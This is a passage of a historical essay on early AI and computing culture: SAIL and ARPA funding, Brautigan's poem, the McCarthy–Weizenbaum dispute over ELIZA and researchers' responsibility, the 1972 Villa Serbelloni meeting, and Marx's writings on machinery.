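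SAIL nevertheless did a great deal for Engelbart's side. McCarthy had argued for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer as if each had it alone, because he needed to work with a machine interactively. By 1971 the laboratory had put a screen on everyone's desk, and Earnest believes it was the first place to do so. He traces the Command key on Apple's keyboards to the "Meta" key on SAIL's. Several people, including Alan Kay and Larry Tesler, left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto and "took the SAIL culture with them". Kay was working at Xerox when Brand interviewed him about the Dynabook, a portable computer that he hoped schools could give to children. It would cost less than $500 and be about the size of a *Whole Earth Catalog*. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, the founders of Apple, also spent time at SAIL.

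The two aims have also come closer together since 1968. Joy complained in 2005 that software only did what he told it to, without understanding a project's goals or working towards them unprompted. He wanted software that could do both in pursuit of Engelbart's dream, but such software would not be far from McCarthy's thinking machine.

### McCarthy and the Defense Department

Anti-war posters hung in the laboratory, but most of its funding came from the military, through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the United States had created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Brand admired the agency and reported that in 1963 it put between $5 million and $8 million into a computing programme under J. C. R. Licklider, with little supervision from Congress. Kay told him that ARPA had paid for 90 per cent of the good things in computer science. Kay said it found good people,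 gave them a lot of money and stepped back, then dropped them if they had done nothing good in three years.

Others at Stanford were less content. In April 1972 a political action group and the student association invited McCarthy to discuss war research on campus. They complained in their letter that the university had helped develop weapons that the United States was using in Vietnam. McCarthy replied that he would come and "defend the propriety" of the AI project, if the format allowed it. He hoped the Defense Department would eventually get good value for its money, although nobody could yet say how basic research would be applied.

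McCarthy gave his fullest defence in the Charles Babbage Institute's *John McCarthy Interview* (1989), which Searson quotes at length. Once ARPA had approved a proposal, he said, "they never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". He said this changed in about 1970, when the agency began asking what researchers would do for it in the next two years. By his account, it also turned against robotics because "we want things that go bang". His date fits the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in late 1969 to restrict the Defense Department to research with a direct connection to military needs.

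Papers from the laboratory's own computer fit the later part of this account better than the earlier part. A draft report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), reviewed the field's progress and its potential military applications. In a letter to the *San Francisco Chronicle* on Stanford AI Lab letterhead (1974), McCarthy answered a professor who had called him naive for believing that the work had no "immediately discernible military applications". In a letter from the Stanford AI Lab (1975), he thanked Licklider, who was back at ARPA, for detailed comments on a proposal. He wrote that the comments made it more likely that "you will get what you need", since all the group leaders now understood ARPA's criteria for support.

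The letter does not disprove McCarthy's account of the 1960s, but it shows how a funder can shape research without supervising it. An agency that never interferes with its researchers has still chosen them, and if it prefers certain projects, researchers will tend to propose those. Searson argues this well, but she has less evidence for her suggestion that ARPA may have funded SAIL's work on robot hands because it wanted autonomous weapons. McCarthy did write in his proposal that machines might be "more expendable" than people, but he also mentioned cost and speed, and she cites no document in which ARPA gives weapons as its reason. McCarthy had a separate quarrel with the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum over what AI researchers should refuse to build.

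### "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace"

In January 1967 Richard Brautigan spent ten days as poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology, where he wrote "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". The Communication Company in San Francisco printed the poem as a single sheet. It was the press of the Diggers, a group of anarchist street performers who believed in giving things away. In April it printed 1,500 copies of a collection of his poems under the same title. The copyright notice, reproduced in the online Brautigan bibliography American Dust, lets anyone reprint the poems provided that they give them away.

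The first of the poem's three stanzas describes a meadow where mammals and computers live in "mutually programming harmony", and the second a forest where deer walk past computers as if they were flowers. In the third, people no longer have to work and have rejoined the other animals, and machines watch over them all. Each stanza begins "I like to think", followed by an interruption in brackets: "and the sooner the better!" in the first, "right now, please!" in the second and "it has to be!" in the third.

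Readers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether Brautigan meant the poem sincerely. Robert Gangewere, who included it in a 1972 anthology on the American environment, noticed that American poets seldom write happily about technology and nature together. He wrote that this made the poem unusual, unless the reader detected irony, in which case it belonged to the mainstream of verse against technology. Writing in *The Hindu* in 2000, Vijay Nambisan took it as sincere and thought nobody could write it any more because it was "too childlike, too innocent". A contributor to a University of Maryland class blog, preserved by MITH (2012), felt a chill at the words "loving grace" and wondered whether it came from the poem or from living in an age of electronic tracking.

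The sceptics have some good evidence in the text. The bracketed asides become more insistent, and "it has to be!" could be the voice of a man trying to convince himself. Brautigan wasn't overawed by scientists either. Another poem from the same residency begins, "I don't care how God-damn smart these guys are: I'm bored."

The case for sincerity is stronger, though. Claude Hayward, who ran the press, recalled that the poem's benign machines suited the group's optimism about computers. Charles Perry, a historian of the Haight-Ashbury district, found that the hope that robots would do all the work was widespread there. Brautigan also seems to have considered "programming" a friendly word. In "It's Raining in Love", from the same collection, the rain is "programming flowers" and keeping the snails happy. He most likely wanted the meadow and knew that he sounded a little silly asking for it.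 Gangewere's remark shows that readers could suspect irony long before the internet, but it is mostly later readers who seem to find being watched chilling.

Erik Davis (2026), who writes about Californian spirituality and technology, treats the doubt itself as the most important thing about the poem in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He says that Brautigan often hid satire or despair behind simple language, but was "riding high" on part of the hippie dream when he wrote this. Davis suggests counting the Diggers' duplicator among the loving machines, since it let people print and give away whatever they liked. The idea is attractive, and it would make the poem's subject much closer to a free press than to AI.

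### From Community Memory to *Wired*

Some of the poem's first admirers built a computer system. During the protests against the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970, a group of Berkeley programmers wrote software to help coordinate campus actions. One of them, Pam Hart, told Brand that they then moved into a San Francisco warehouse, called themselves Resource One and telephoned everyone in the city connected with computers. Transamerica, a financial company, gave them an XDS 940 computer that had cost $300,000 new. Without Brand's knowledge, they also borrowed $8,000 from the money he had given away at the party marking the end of the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

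In 1973 Resource One's machine became the centre of Community Memory, an electronic bulletin board with a terminal at Leopold's record shop in Berkeley. Anyone could walk in, read the notices and type a new one. Roszak (2000), in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, records that Community Memory's parent organisation was called Loving Grace Cybernetics, after Brautigan's poem. The name is direct evidence that the poem had reached people who worked with computers. Community Memory was a communications system and did not use artificial intelligence.

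The project also crosses the line Turner draws between the New Left and the New Communalists. Its founders came to computers through a protest movement, and one of them, Lee Felsenstein, had taken part in the Berkeley protests of 1964. Hart told Brand that people wanted to know how computers are "used against them", which is a New Left concern. Yet some of the project's money came from the New Communalists' catalogue. Turner's categories are better for distinguishing ideas about how to change society than for sorting the people who held them.

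Roszak had spent years watching people he sympathised with fall in love with computers. He quoted Brautigan's poem in full as the perfect expression of their hope that high technology would take them back to nature, a hope he called naive and idealistic. He criticised the activists for believing that access to information would free people, "as if information were what radical social change most requires". He also doubted the alliance could last, because the military-industrial complex depended on enormous technological systems and had no interest in communal values.

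In 1984 Brand helped organise the first Hackers Conference, where he told the audience that "information wants to be free". He had also said that it wants to be expensive because it is so valuable, but people seldom quote that part. Soon afterwards he co-founded the WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), an early online community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kevin Kelly, who had worked with him on the conference, became executive editor of *Wired*, the magazine that from 1993 presented the internet as a revolution in personal freedom.

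Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron attacked this outlook in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology". They argued that West Coast writers had combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with the free-market enthusiasm of the 1980s, and now promised that technology would free everyone if governments stayed out of the way. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money, much of it military, had built the computer industry and the internet, and that these writers ignored the poor, many of them black, who could not afford to take part. They also gave some credit to hobbyists, who had written important software in their spare time.

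Their description fits some later admirers of Brand closely. The libertarian magazine Reason ended its review of Turner's book by praising markets and technologies as an arena for liberation, and saying that people and technology want to be free just as information does. The description fits Hart's collective poorly, because the collective made decisions by consensus and planned to charge rich health centres so that free clinics would not have to pay. Both libertarians and collectives like Hart's could use the hippies' language, but by the 1990s it was more useful to businesses.

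### The poem after 2011

The British film-maker Adam Curtis used Brautigan's title for a BBC series in 2011. Curtis argued that people had come to see themselves as parts of self-regulating systems, and that this idea was false and politically convenient. The Marginalian's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2012) quotes his conclusion that the picture of people as "helpless computing machines" excuses their failure to change the world. In the second film, Curtis plays a recording of Brautigan reading the poem, then turns to the communes, whose members had banned politics and trusted the group to balance itself. According to Curtis, this left the strongest personalities free to bully the others. Here he was attacking the New Communalists' central belief much more than the machines.

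Dario Amodei used the title more hopefully for an essay in October 2024. He considered what could go right if companies build AI that is cleverer than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and runs in millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He didn't expect such machines to solve everything at once, because experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow people down. Within those limits, he thought, AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He also discussed mental health, poverty, peace and government, and what people would do for work and meaning.

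Little of this comes from Brautigan, whose poem Amodei doesn't discuss. The poem places computers in a meadow, while the essay has them do medical research. Amodei insists that his AI would be more than a tool for analysing data, since it would plan and carry out nearly everything that biologists do. In 1960s terms, he gave a hippie's title to a more ambitious version of McCarthy's project. He and Brautigan share the hope that machines will look after people kindly, though a reader who hears irony in the poem may find its title an odd choice for an optimist.

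Davis returned to both texts in September 2026, prompted by a newer essay in which Amodei wanted to slow AI development. He credits the older essay with careful hedging and finds in it a "soft transhumanism", because it imagines people with the freedom to remake themselves. But he can no longer imagine the benefits outweighing the harms. If AI makes cancer research ten or a hundred times more productive, he reasons, it may do the same for scams, surveillance and weapons. This is a fair objection to counting only the benefits, but the harms may not grow at the same rate, since people can also use AI to defend themselves.

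### Counterculture or Cold War

The counterculture's influence on personal computing is well documented, with memoirs, loans and company names as evidence for each step. Resource One's machine led to Community Memory, and Felsenstein later helped found the Homebrew Computer Club, where Wozniak was a regular. Roszak had good reason to wish otherwise, but he agreed that some of the same rebels and drop-outs helped lay the foundations of California's computer industry.

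Joy objected even to this, pointing out that personal computers later adopted abilities that had come from universities and laboratories on the East Coast, in England and in the upper Midwest. By 1967 the University of Michigan had a system that 30 to 40 people could use at once, with shared files and virtual memory, a method of running programs larger than a machine's main memory. Joy had studied at Michigan and was defending his own tradition, but he cited specific dates and machines. His examples suggest that the counterculture influenced what people wanted small computers for more than how the machines worked.

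The evidence is much thinner for artificial intelligence. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Claude Shannon's work inspired McCarthy, and the two men together organised a conference on automata in 1952. McCarthy had written his definition of a thinking machine by 1956, eleven years before Brautigan's poem. MIT's AI researchers, whom ARPA also funded, worked on chess, vision and robot arms three thousand miles from Haight-Ashbury. If hippies had been essential to the research, Stanford's programme should have differed more from MIT's than it did.

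McCarthy had some direct experience of the counterculture from taking part in the Midpeninsula Free University, where anybody could offer a course. In the 1980s he concluded that the counterculture had had its chance and "proved wanting". By then he was calling himself an enthusiast for technological progress, capitalism and AI.

Historians who begin with the Cold War can explain more about the research. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that computing and AI grew up around American military aims, including the close integration of people with machines. McCarthy's proposal for time-sharing offers some support for this, since Earnest says it was partly inspired by SAGE, the computer system for defending North America against air attack. Earnest had helped to develop SAGE before he came to the laboratory.

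A budget cannot explain the elvish door signs, or why Kay wanted to give computers to children. The budget explanation is also partly compatible with Turner's history. Turner thinks that people in the research laboratories of the 1940s already collaborated in networks that crossed the usual lines of authority, and that the artists Brand admired worked in much the same way. If he is right, the hippies took some of their informality, along with their cybernetics, from people who had designed weapons.

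The military also still funds AI research. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Defense Department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers. They call this funding "enlistment".

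## The 1970s dispute over the responsibility of AI researchers

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s, partly with money from the Defense Department agency that also funded McCarthy's laboratory. ELIZA held typed conversations in English, and historians usually call it the first chatbot. People's reactions to it helped make Weizenbaum the best-known critic of AI among computer scientists.

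### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966) explained the ELIZA program in enough detail for others to copy it.

1. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right for words in its dictionary of keywords. If it finds several, it prefers the one with the highest rank.
2. It cuts the text at a comma or full stop, so that it only ever deals with one phrase.
3. It tries the templates that belong to the keyword. One template for "you" fits any sentence in which "me" comes somewhere after "you".
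4. It takes whatever stands between those two words, here "hate", and puts it into a stock phrase: "What makes you think I hate you".

ELIZA does not interpret the word "hate" and would treat any other verb the same way. When it finds no keyword, it prints a remark that would suit almost anything, or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user who has complained about a boyfriend and a father types only "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the boyfriend made the user come here. The program returns to the earlier complaint because it has found no keyword in "Bullies", though the question sounds like a therapist's insight.

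ELIZA took its keywords and phrases from a separate script, and the most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum picked this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

Nobody had seen ELIZA's original code for about fifty years when Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane, Hay and colleagues got the program running again in December 2024, along with its supporting software, around 2,600 lines in all. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), they describe how they did this and say they think it unclear whether Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as AI or as "a bit of an anti-AI". His 1966 paper gives some support to the second reading, since he opens it by remarking that a program's "magic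 crumbles away" once somebody explains it, and then explains ELIZA.

Some users treated ELIZA like a person even though they knew it understood nothing. Weizenbaum often told a story about his secretary, who was one of them and behaved as though he had walked in on a private conversation. He came to believe that such programs could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Uenuma, 2026, *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). It also disturbed him that psychiatrists took his parody of a therapist seriously.

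This evidence is all anecdotal. The geneticist Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, asked whether users were confused, or knew they were talking to themselves and found it useful. The secretary's behaviour fits either answer, because people also want privacy when they write a diary. ELIZA cannot have been the only cause of Weizenbaum's change of mind. At a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965, before the ELIZA paper came out, he was already calling computers potentially dangerous and urging his colleagues to learn to refuse some work.

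### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a machine can do given the rules and the data. Choosing takes judgement, which people acquire by living among other people and caring what happens to them. Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might make a legal or psychiatric decision and even get it right. But he argued that it would do so on grounds no person should accept, and that nobody should give it the task.

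The Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed the book into two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

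A more intelligent computer would not refute premise 2. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He had claimed that its intelligence would always be alien to people in some matters, because it would learn from different experience.

The conclusion also needs a premise that Buchanan's version leaves out, that a person who gets help from an alien intelligence is being treated as less than whole. Weizenbaum argued for this premise by comparing therapists with surgeons. In his view, a surgeon has to see the patient as an object while cutting but should remember that the patient is a person, and nobody should encourage patients to see themselves as objects. He feared that machine therapy would make its patients see themselves that way. He presented this as a belief, though researchers could at least partly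 test it by asking the patients.

His wider target was the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as a question about means. A University of St Andrews lecture on the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, highlights an example from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed using landmines on a large scale instead.

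Weizenbaum asked researchers to give up projects that attack life itself or replace "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and to avoid work with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. He opposed research on speech recognition because he expected governments to use the technology for snooping. In his response to McCarthy, he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cables and telexes. Lederberg agreed that speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but added that it could also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words.

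Weizenbaum named the influences on the book. He thanked Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of technology, for reading the whole manuscript. Mumford had described modern society as a "megamachine" with people for parts. Weizenbaum also listed Theodore Roszak, whose attack on technocracy had given the counterculture its name, along with Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul and Max Horkheimer.

Weizenbaum also had personal reasons. He was born in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany with his family in 1936, according to a 2008 tribute by the technology critic Nicholas Carr on Edge. In the book, Weizenbaum wrote that people had learned nothing since then and that civilisation was in as much danger as it had been at that time.

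Lederberg thought this part of the argument confused. He argued that the worst tyrannies, including Nazism, had never doubted that human life was special, but had merely thought their own people more special than others. This is a good answer to anyone who blames Nazism on a mechanical view of life, but a weaker one to Weizenbaum's fear that people will treat others as objects, because believers in a master race do that too. Lederberg conceded that people who hand moral decisions to machines out of laziness could bring about another holocaust.

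### McCarthy's and Michie's replies

In a draft review of Weizenbaum's book that March, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum was using computers to support the claim by Mumford, Roszak and Ellul that the scientific worldview is morally wrong. He added that the book's complaint about analysing living things into parts, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology. Weizenbaum wrote to Mumford the same month that McCarthy had accused him of learning his style from Mumford, and had been puzzled to see Weizenbaum so pleased.

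A month later, McCarthy (1976) made a fuller case in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He answered Weizenbaum's claim about alien experience by pointing to people who are deaf and blind, whose view of the world is surprisingly similar to everyone else's. If they can understand other people despite such different experience, a computer might too. The example weakens Weizenbaum's claim but does not defeat it, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies and grow up among human beings.

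His reply to the attack on "rationality" was stronger. He argued that when the Defense Department or anybody else puts wrong assumptions into a computer and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are at fault, and people find that out by reasoning better. He also didn't see why machine therapy should be immoral if researchers tested its benefits and side effects as they would test any other treatment, though he thought work on it was premature.

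McCarthy worried most about who would enforce Weizenbaum's morality. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, including work on computer therapy by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby. McCarthy argued that once people accept that description, they will ask how to prevent the research. He thought some activists already wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work. He asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity.

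Weizenbaum said he was only asking scientists to obey their own inner voice. Buchanan replied that other people cannot know what a scientist's conscience has told him, so his consulting it does not make them any safer. Buchanan preferred programs that could show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that a doctor or manager could overrule them.

Both men made concessions. Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know that his children were his own, and McCarthy withdrew his statement that science is the main source of knowledge. He now claimed only that it was the main reliable source of general knowledge, and admitted that this didn't satisfy him either. Weizenbaum agreed that his opponents were not bad people, though he thought some of their views were dangerous. McCarthy proposed a public debate at MIT. The two were still exchanging messages in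 1986, and McCarthy (1986) wrote in *Reply to Weizenbaum* that he had already discussed these views "at more than sufficient length".

In Britain the book's best-known opponent was Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker and geneticist who had co-founded the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, quotes his review. Michie believed that reason, knowledge and technology were on balance forces for good, and expected any committed scientist who agreed to react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". He also had practical proposals. In 1972 he had recommended both procedures for auditing computer programs and software that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. On this view, researchers should respond to a program that nobody understands by studying how to understand it, whereas Weizenbaum would sometimes have chosen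 not to write the program.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

McCarthy and Michie had discussed the dangers of machine intelligence four years before the book appeared, at a conference that Michie organised with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Ten men met from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy. Powell reconstructs the meeting from archives in New York and London, which show that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker, although an earlier history had stated that he refused to come. Powell lists him at MIT, but Lane and colleagues note that he had moved to Stanford in 1962.

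The others included Cordell Green of Stanford, the logician John Alan Robinson, and researchers from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, also came, but the villa's director counted her among the wives, and Green did not mention her in his outline of the meeting. The director said afterwards that the group had badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

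Michie chose the reading, which included I. J. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and an article by Weizenbaum from the same year, so the group encountered Weizenbaum's objections early. Michie also relied on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh. Gregory considered the possibility of a machine judge and argued that nobody could settle the matter by measuring outcomes because it was a moral question, a position close to Weizenbaum's.

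Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would approach the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether they would cause human intellectual life to wither or improve. He also asked whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". He later gave the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in 1973.

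Green's outline lists the risks the group discussed. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Automatic systems running cities might disregard human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or help democratic majorities to watch, persuade and coerce everyone else. Countries might enter "cut-throat competition" to develop it. The group was undecided about whether people merging with machines into "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

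They also discussed remedies, such as having the state monitor access to large databases and researching programs that could understand other programs. Yet the statement they all signed did not commit them to any action. In it, they acknowledged that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

### Powell's two reasons and the Lighthill report

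Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and gives two reasons for it. One was optimism about the technology. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, McCarthy wrote that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. If so, it made sense to build AI first and then use it to decide how to deal with AI. Good had reasoned similarly when he expected an ultraintelligent machine to explain how to control it.

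The other reason was money. In 1972 Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, submitted a report on British AI research to the Science Research Council, which published it the following year. He wanted to move funding away from "building robots" and towards biomedical and industrial applications, and was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie had seen the danger coming, and wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

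Powell shows that the conference changed over the same period. In April 1971 Michie planned a discussion titled "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", which would cover threats such as unemployment and military dangers. By the time of the meeting, "implications" had replaced "responsibility" in the title, and Green's outline gave roughly as much space to benefits as to threats. The benefits included help for artists and an "overwhelming" contribution to science.

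The timing makes it plausible that Lighthill's report influenced the agenda, which is all Powell claims. It is weaker evidence that the group was insincere, because someone can list dangers and honestly believe it is too soon to act on them, particularly when the machines of the time could barely stack blocks. Michie's later behaviour also suggests that he did not want to avoid the subject. After he lost funding because of the report, he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications, then tried to arrange follow-up meetings in Greece for 1974, 1975 and 1976. He could not find enough money or participants, and his colleagues' lack of interest is better evidence for Powell's general point than anything Michie did.

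### Politics and positions on AI

In his first draft, McCarthy had also written that Weizenbaum's book owed something to the New Left. Weizenbaum replied that people used to say "pinko" or "commie" for the same purpose. McCarthy, whose own father had worked for the American Communist newspaper, admitted that the reference to the New Left was not central. But he refused to drop his defence of the Defense Department, because he thought scientists' estrangement from it had harmed the country. In the same reply he called the activists of Science for the People "thugs". By then, his Communist upbringing clearly no longer guided his politics, though he did not declare his enthusiasm for capitalism until the 1980s.

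Michie had been a Communist himself. According to Powell, he left the party in the 1950s but remained a socialist, and spent years as science correspondent of the *Daily Worker*, the British namesake of the paper that had employed McCarthy's father. Michie invited the Labour politician Shirley Williams to one of the planned meetings in Greece and later put her on the board of his Turing Institute in Glasgow. In 1977 he raised the social effects of machine intelligence at a workshop in Leningrad.

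Michie sided with McCarthy against Weizenbaum, even though Powell describes Weizenbaum, too, as influenced by socialism. Three men are too few for a general rule, but they show that a socialist could want more AI research or less of it. Their politics are a better guide to whom they trusted to supervise the research. Michie looked to Labour politicians and to colleagues in the Soviet Union, while McCarthy distrusted anyone who wanted a veto over science. Weizenbaum fits this pattern less well, since in the book he relied on individual conscience more than on government.

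Weizenbaum's admirers today are just as mixed. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), from a magazine that favours small communities and tradition, presents him as having seen early what is wrong with chatbots. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, from the American left, values him as a social critic and stresses how much of his colleagues' research served the military. A research institute in Germany is named after him, and the German translation of his book reached its fifteenth printing in 2020 (Sarasin 2022).

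On the centenary of Weizenbaum's birth, Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) remembered him mainly for his work for disarmament. Weizenbaum and Terry Winograd, an AI researcher known for his work on language, helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. In 1976 McCarthy had cited Winograd's research as respectable science that Weizenbaum dismissed too readily.

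## Marx on machines and his readers

Joseph Weizenbaum and Donald Michie could both have quoted Karl Marx in support of their opposing views, because Marx gave two accounts of how machinery affects capitalism. He wrote in a notebook in 1858 that machines would eventually make capitalism unworkable, but in the account he published in 1867, they strengthen employers.

### The unpaid part of the working day

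Marx's published account begins with wages. A worker sells an employer the capacity to work for a day, and the wage pays for what the worker needs to live on. If the worker produces value equal to the wage in part of the day, the employer gets the value produced in the rest of the day for nothing. Marx calls the paid part of the day's work necessary labour and the unpaid part surplus labour. Surplus labour produces surplus value, which he considered the source of all profit.

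Suppose a worker has an eight-hour day and produces enough to cover the wage in four hours. The other four are unpaid, so the ratio of unpaid to paid time is 100 per cent. If machinery then halves the labour needed to produce food, clothes and everything else workers buy, wages can fall by half and still buy the same goods. The worker now covers the wage in two hours and works the other six unpaid. The day is the same length, but the ratio has risen to 300 per cent. Marx's own example in *Capital Volume One* is a twelve-hour day that goes from ten paid hours and two unpaid to nine paid and three unpaid. He calls the gain relative surplus value, to distinguish it from what employers gain by lengthening the day.

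To lower wages, the machinery has to cheapen things that workers buy, or the materials and tools for making them. Cheaper yachts would not affect wages. But employers don't have to intend to lower wages. Marx describes a trade in which a day's labour produces twelve articles worth a shilling each. One employer doubles his output, which lowers the value of each article to ninepence, and he sells at tenpence to undercut the others. After paying for materials and the usual wages, he has three shillings left each day instead of one. His competitors have to copy him, and once they all do, the extra profit disappears but the lower price remains.

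Marx thought that a machine creates no new value. It passes its own value on to its products as it wears out, so a loom that lasts for a thousand rolls of cloth adds a thousandth of its value to each. He also noticed that employers compare the cost of a machine with the wages it saves, which are less than the value the replaced workers would have produced. He imagined a machine that costs £3,000, the same as a year's wages for the 150 men it replaces. If half of their day is unpaid, those men produce £6,000 of new value in the year. A machine costing £4,000 would therefore save a good deal of labour, but the employer would lose money by buying it. Marx's real example was an American stone-breaking machine, which the English didn't use because they paid stone-breakers so little.

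Marx also saw a limit to what machinery could do for employers. Twenty-four workers who each do one unpaid hour a day supply 24 unpaid hours. If a machine reduces them to two, those two could supply the same amount only by working twelve hours a day for no wages. *Capital* presents this limit as a reason for employers to keep the remaining workers at their machines for as long as possible, not as a cause of capitalism's collapse.

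### The Fragment on Machines

Marx had been less cautious in the winter of 1857 to 1858. A worldwide commercial crisis had begun, he expected revolution to follow, and he was filling notebooks in a hurry. In the pages now called *The Fragment on Machines*, he describes a factory so automatic that the worker only stands beside the process and supervises it. Its output depends far more on science and technology than on how long people work. Marx calls machines "the power of knowledge, objectified", and he takes their spread as a sign of how far the "general intellect", a phrase he wrote in English, has come to control social life.

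Capitalism still measures wealth in hours of labour, even though employers do all they can to reduce those hours. Marx thought this could not last. Once labour is no longer the main source of wealth, he argued, labour time must stop being its measure, and production for exchange breaks down. Society could then cut necessary work to a minimum and give everybody time for art and science. He didn't think machines alone would bring this about. As long as employers control them, he wrote, the most advanced machines force people to work longer than they did with the crudest tools. Workers would have to take over their own surplus labour.

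Marx used the phrase "general intellect" only once in the notebooks, and scholars have linked it to Aristotle and Rousseau. In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli proposes a closer source, an 1824 book by the socialist William Thompson that uses the phrase and warns that knowledge could become detached from labour and opposed to it. Marx quotes that warning in *Capital*, so he knew the book by 1867. But *The London Magazine* wrote of the country's "general intellect" in 1828, so Marx could have picked up the phrase elsewhere.

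### The workerists and their critics

Hardly anybody could have read the Fragment before a Moscow publisher began to bring out the notebooks in 1939, so it did not influence the end of work that the factory manager promises in *R.U.R.* It became famous in Italy, where Raniero Panzieri printed a translation in 1964 under the title still used today. The translation appeared in the journal of the workerists, Marxists who studied the big northern factories and thought that workers' resistance drove employers to change their technology. *General Intellect*, an article in the philosophy journal *Krisis*, credits Panzieri and the translator Enzo Grillo with a completely new reading, in which abstract knowledge becomes the main productive force. Panzieri argued that employers had built their power into the machinery, and that a change of owner would not be enough to remove it. He did not conclude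 that technical progress would bring socialism.

Antonio Negri went further in a seminar in Paris in 1978, arguing that labour time had already stopped measuring value and that employers kept the wage system going by political force. Paolo Virno, writing from 1990 onwards, located the general intellect in living people rather than in machines. He meant their ability to talk, learn and work together, which a company can hire but cannot own. Virno compared the Marxists who kept quoting the Fragment to heroes in westerns who recite the Old Testament when they are in trouble. By then he thought that much of what Marx described had come about without freeing anyone.

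Chatbots are hard to reconcile with Virno's version, because companies build them from what millions of people have written and own the result. Pasquinelli had made a similar objection in 2019, arguing that the Italians stressed living knowledge so much that they neglected the machines and measuring instruments that capture it.

Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that Marx simply made a mistake in 1858 and later corrected it. He divides the argument into four claims and has an answer to each:

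1. Machines push direct labour out of production. Heinrich replies that an employer installs a machine only if it adds less to costs than it saves in wages, so machines will not displace labour without limit.
2. Knowledge replaces labour as the great source of wealth. If wealth means useful goods, labour was never their only source, since soil and tools contribute too. If it means value, the labour that went into the machines still counts.
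3. Labour time stops measuring wealth. Heinrich answers that the hours one person puts in never measured value, which depends on the average labour that society needs to make a thing.
4. Production for exchange collapses. Even if value did become hard to measure, Marx does not explain why production should stop.

Heinrich thinks Marx overlooked these gaps because he expected the crisis of 1857 to end capitalism. The crisis soon passed, and capitalism emerged stronger. In *Capital*, Marx reduces the contradiction to a riddle from the eighteenth-century economist François Quesnay, who asked why capitalists, caring only for exchange value, keep lowering the exchange value of their goods. Marx answers that they care about the surplus. In *Marx against Marx* (2019), Spence also finds the Fragment inconsistent with the rest of Marx's work, and thinks its main subject is machinery as a form of capital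 rather than the general intellect.

Heinrich's answers about wealth and its measure depend on the theory of value in *Capital*, so they will not persuade a reader who doubts it. His answer about collapse does not, and it refutes the Fragment's prediction. But the Fragment has held up fairly well as a description of industries that depend more on accumulated knowledge than on hours of work.

### Braverman and deskilling

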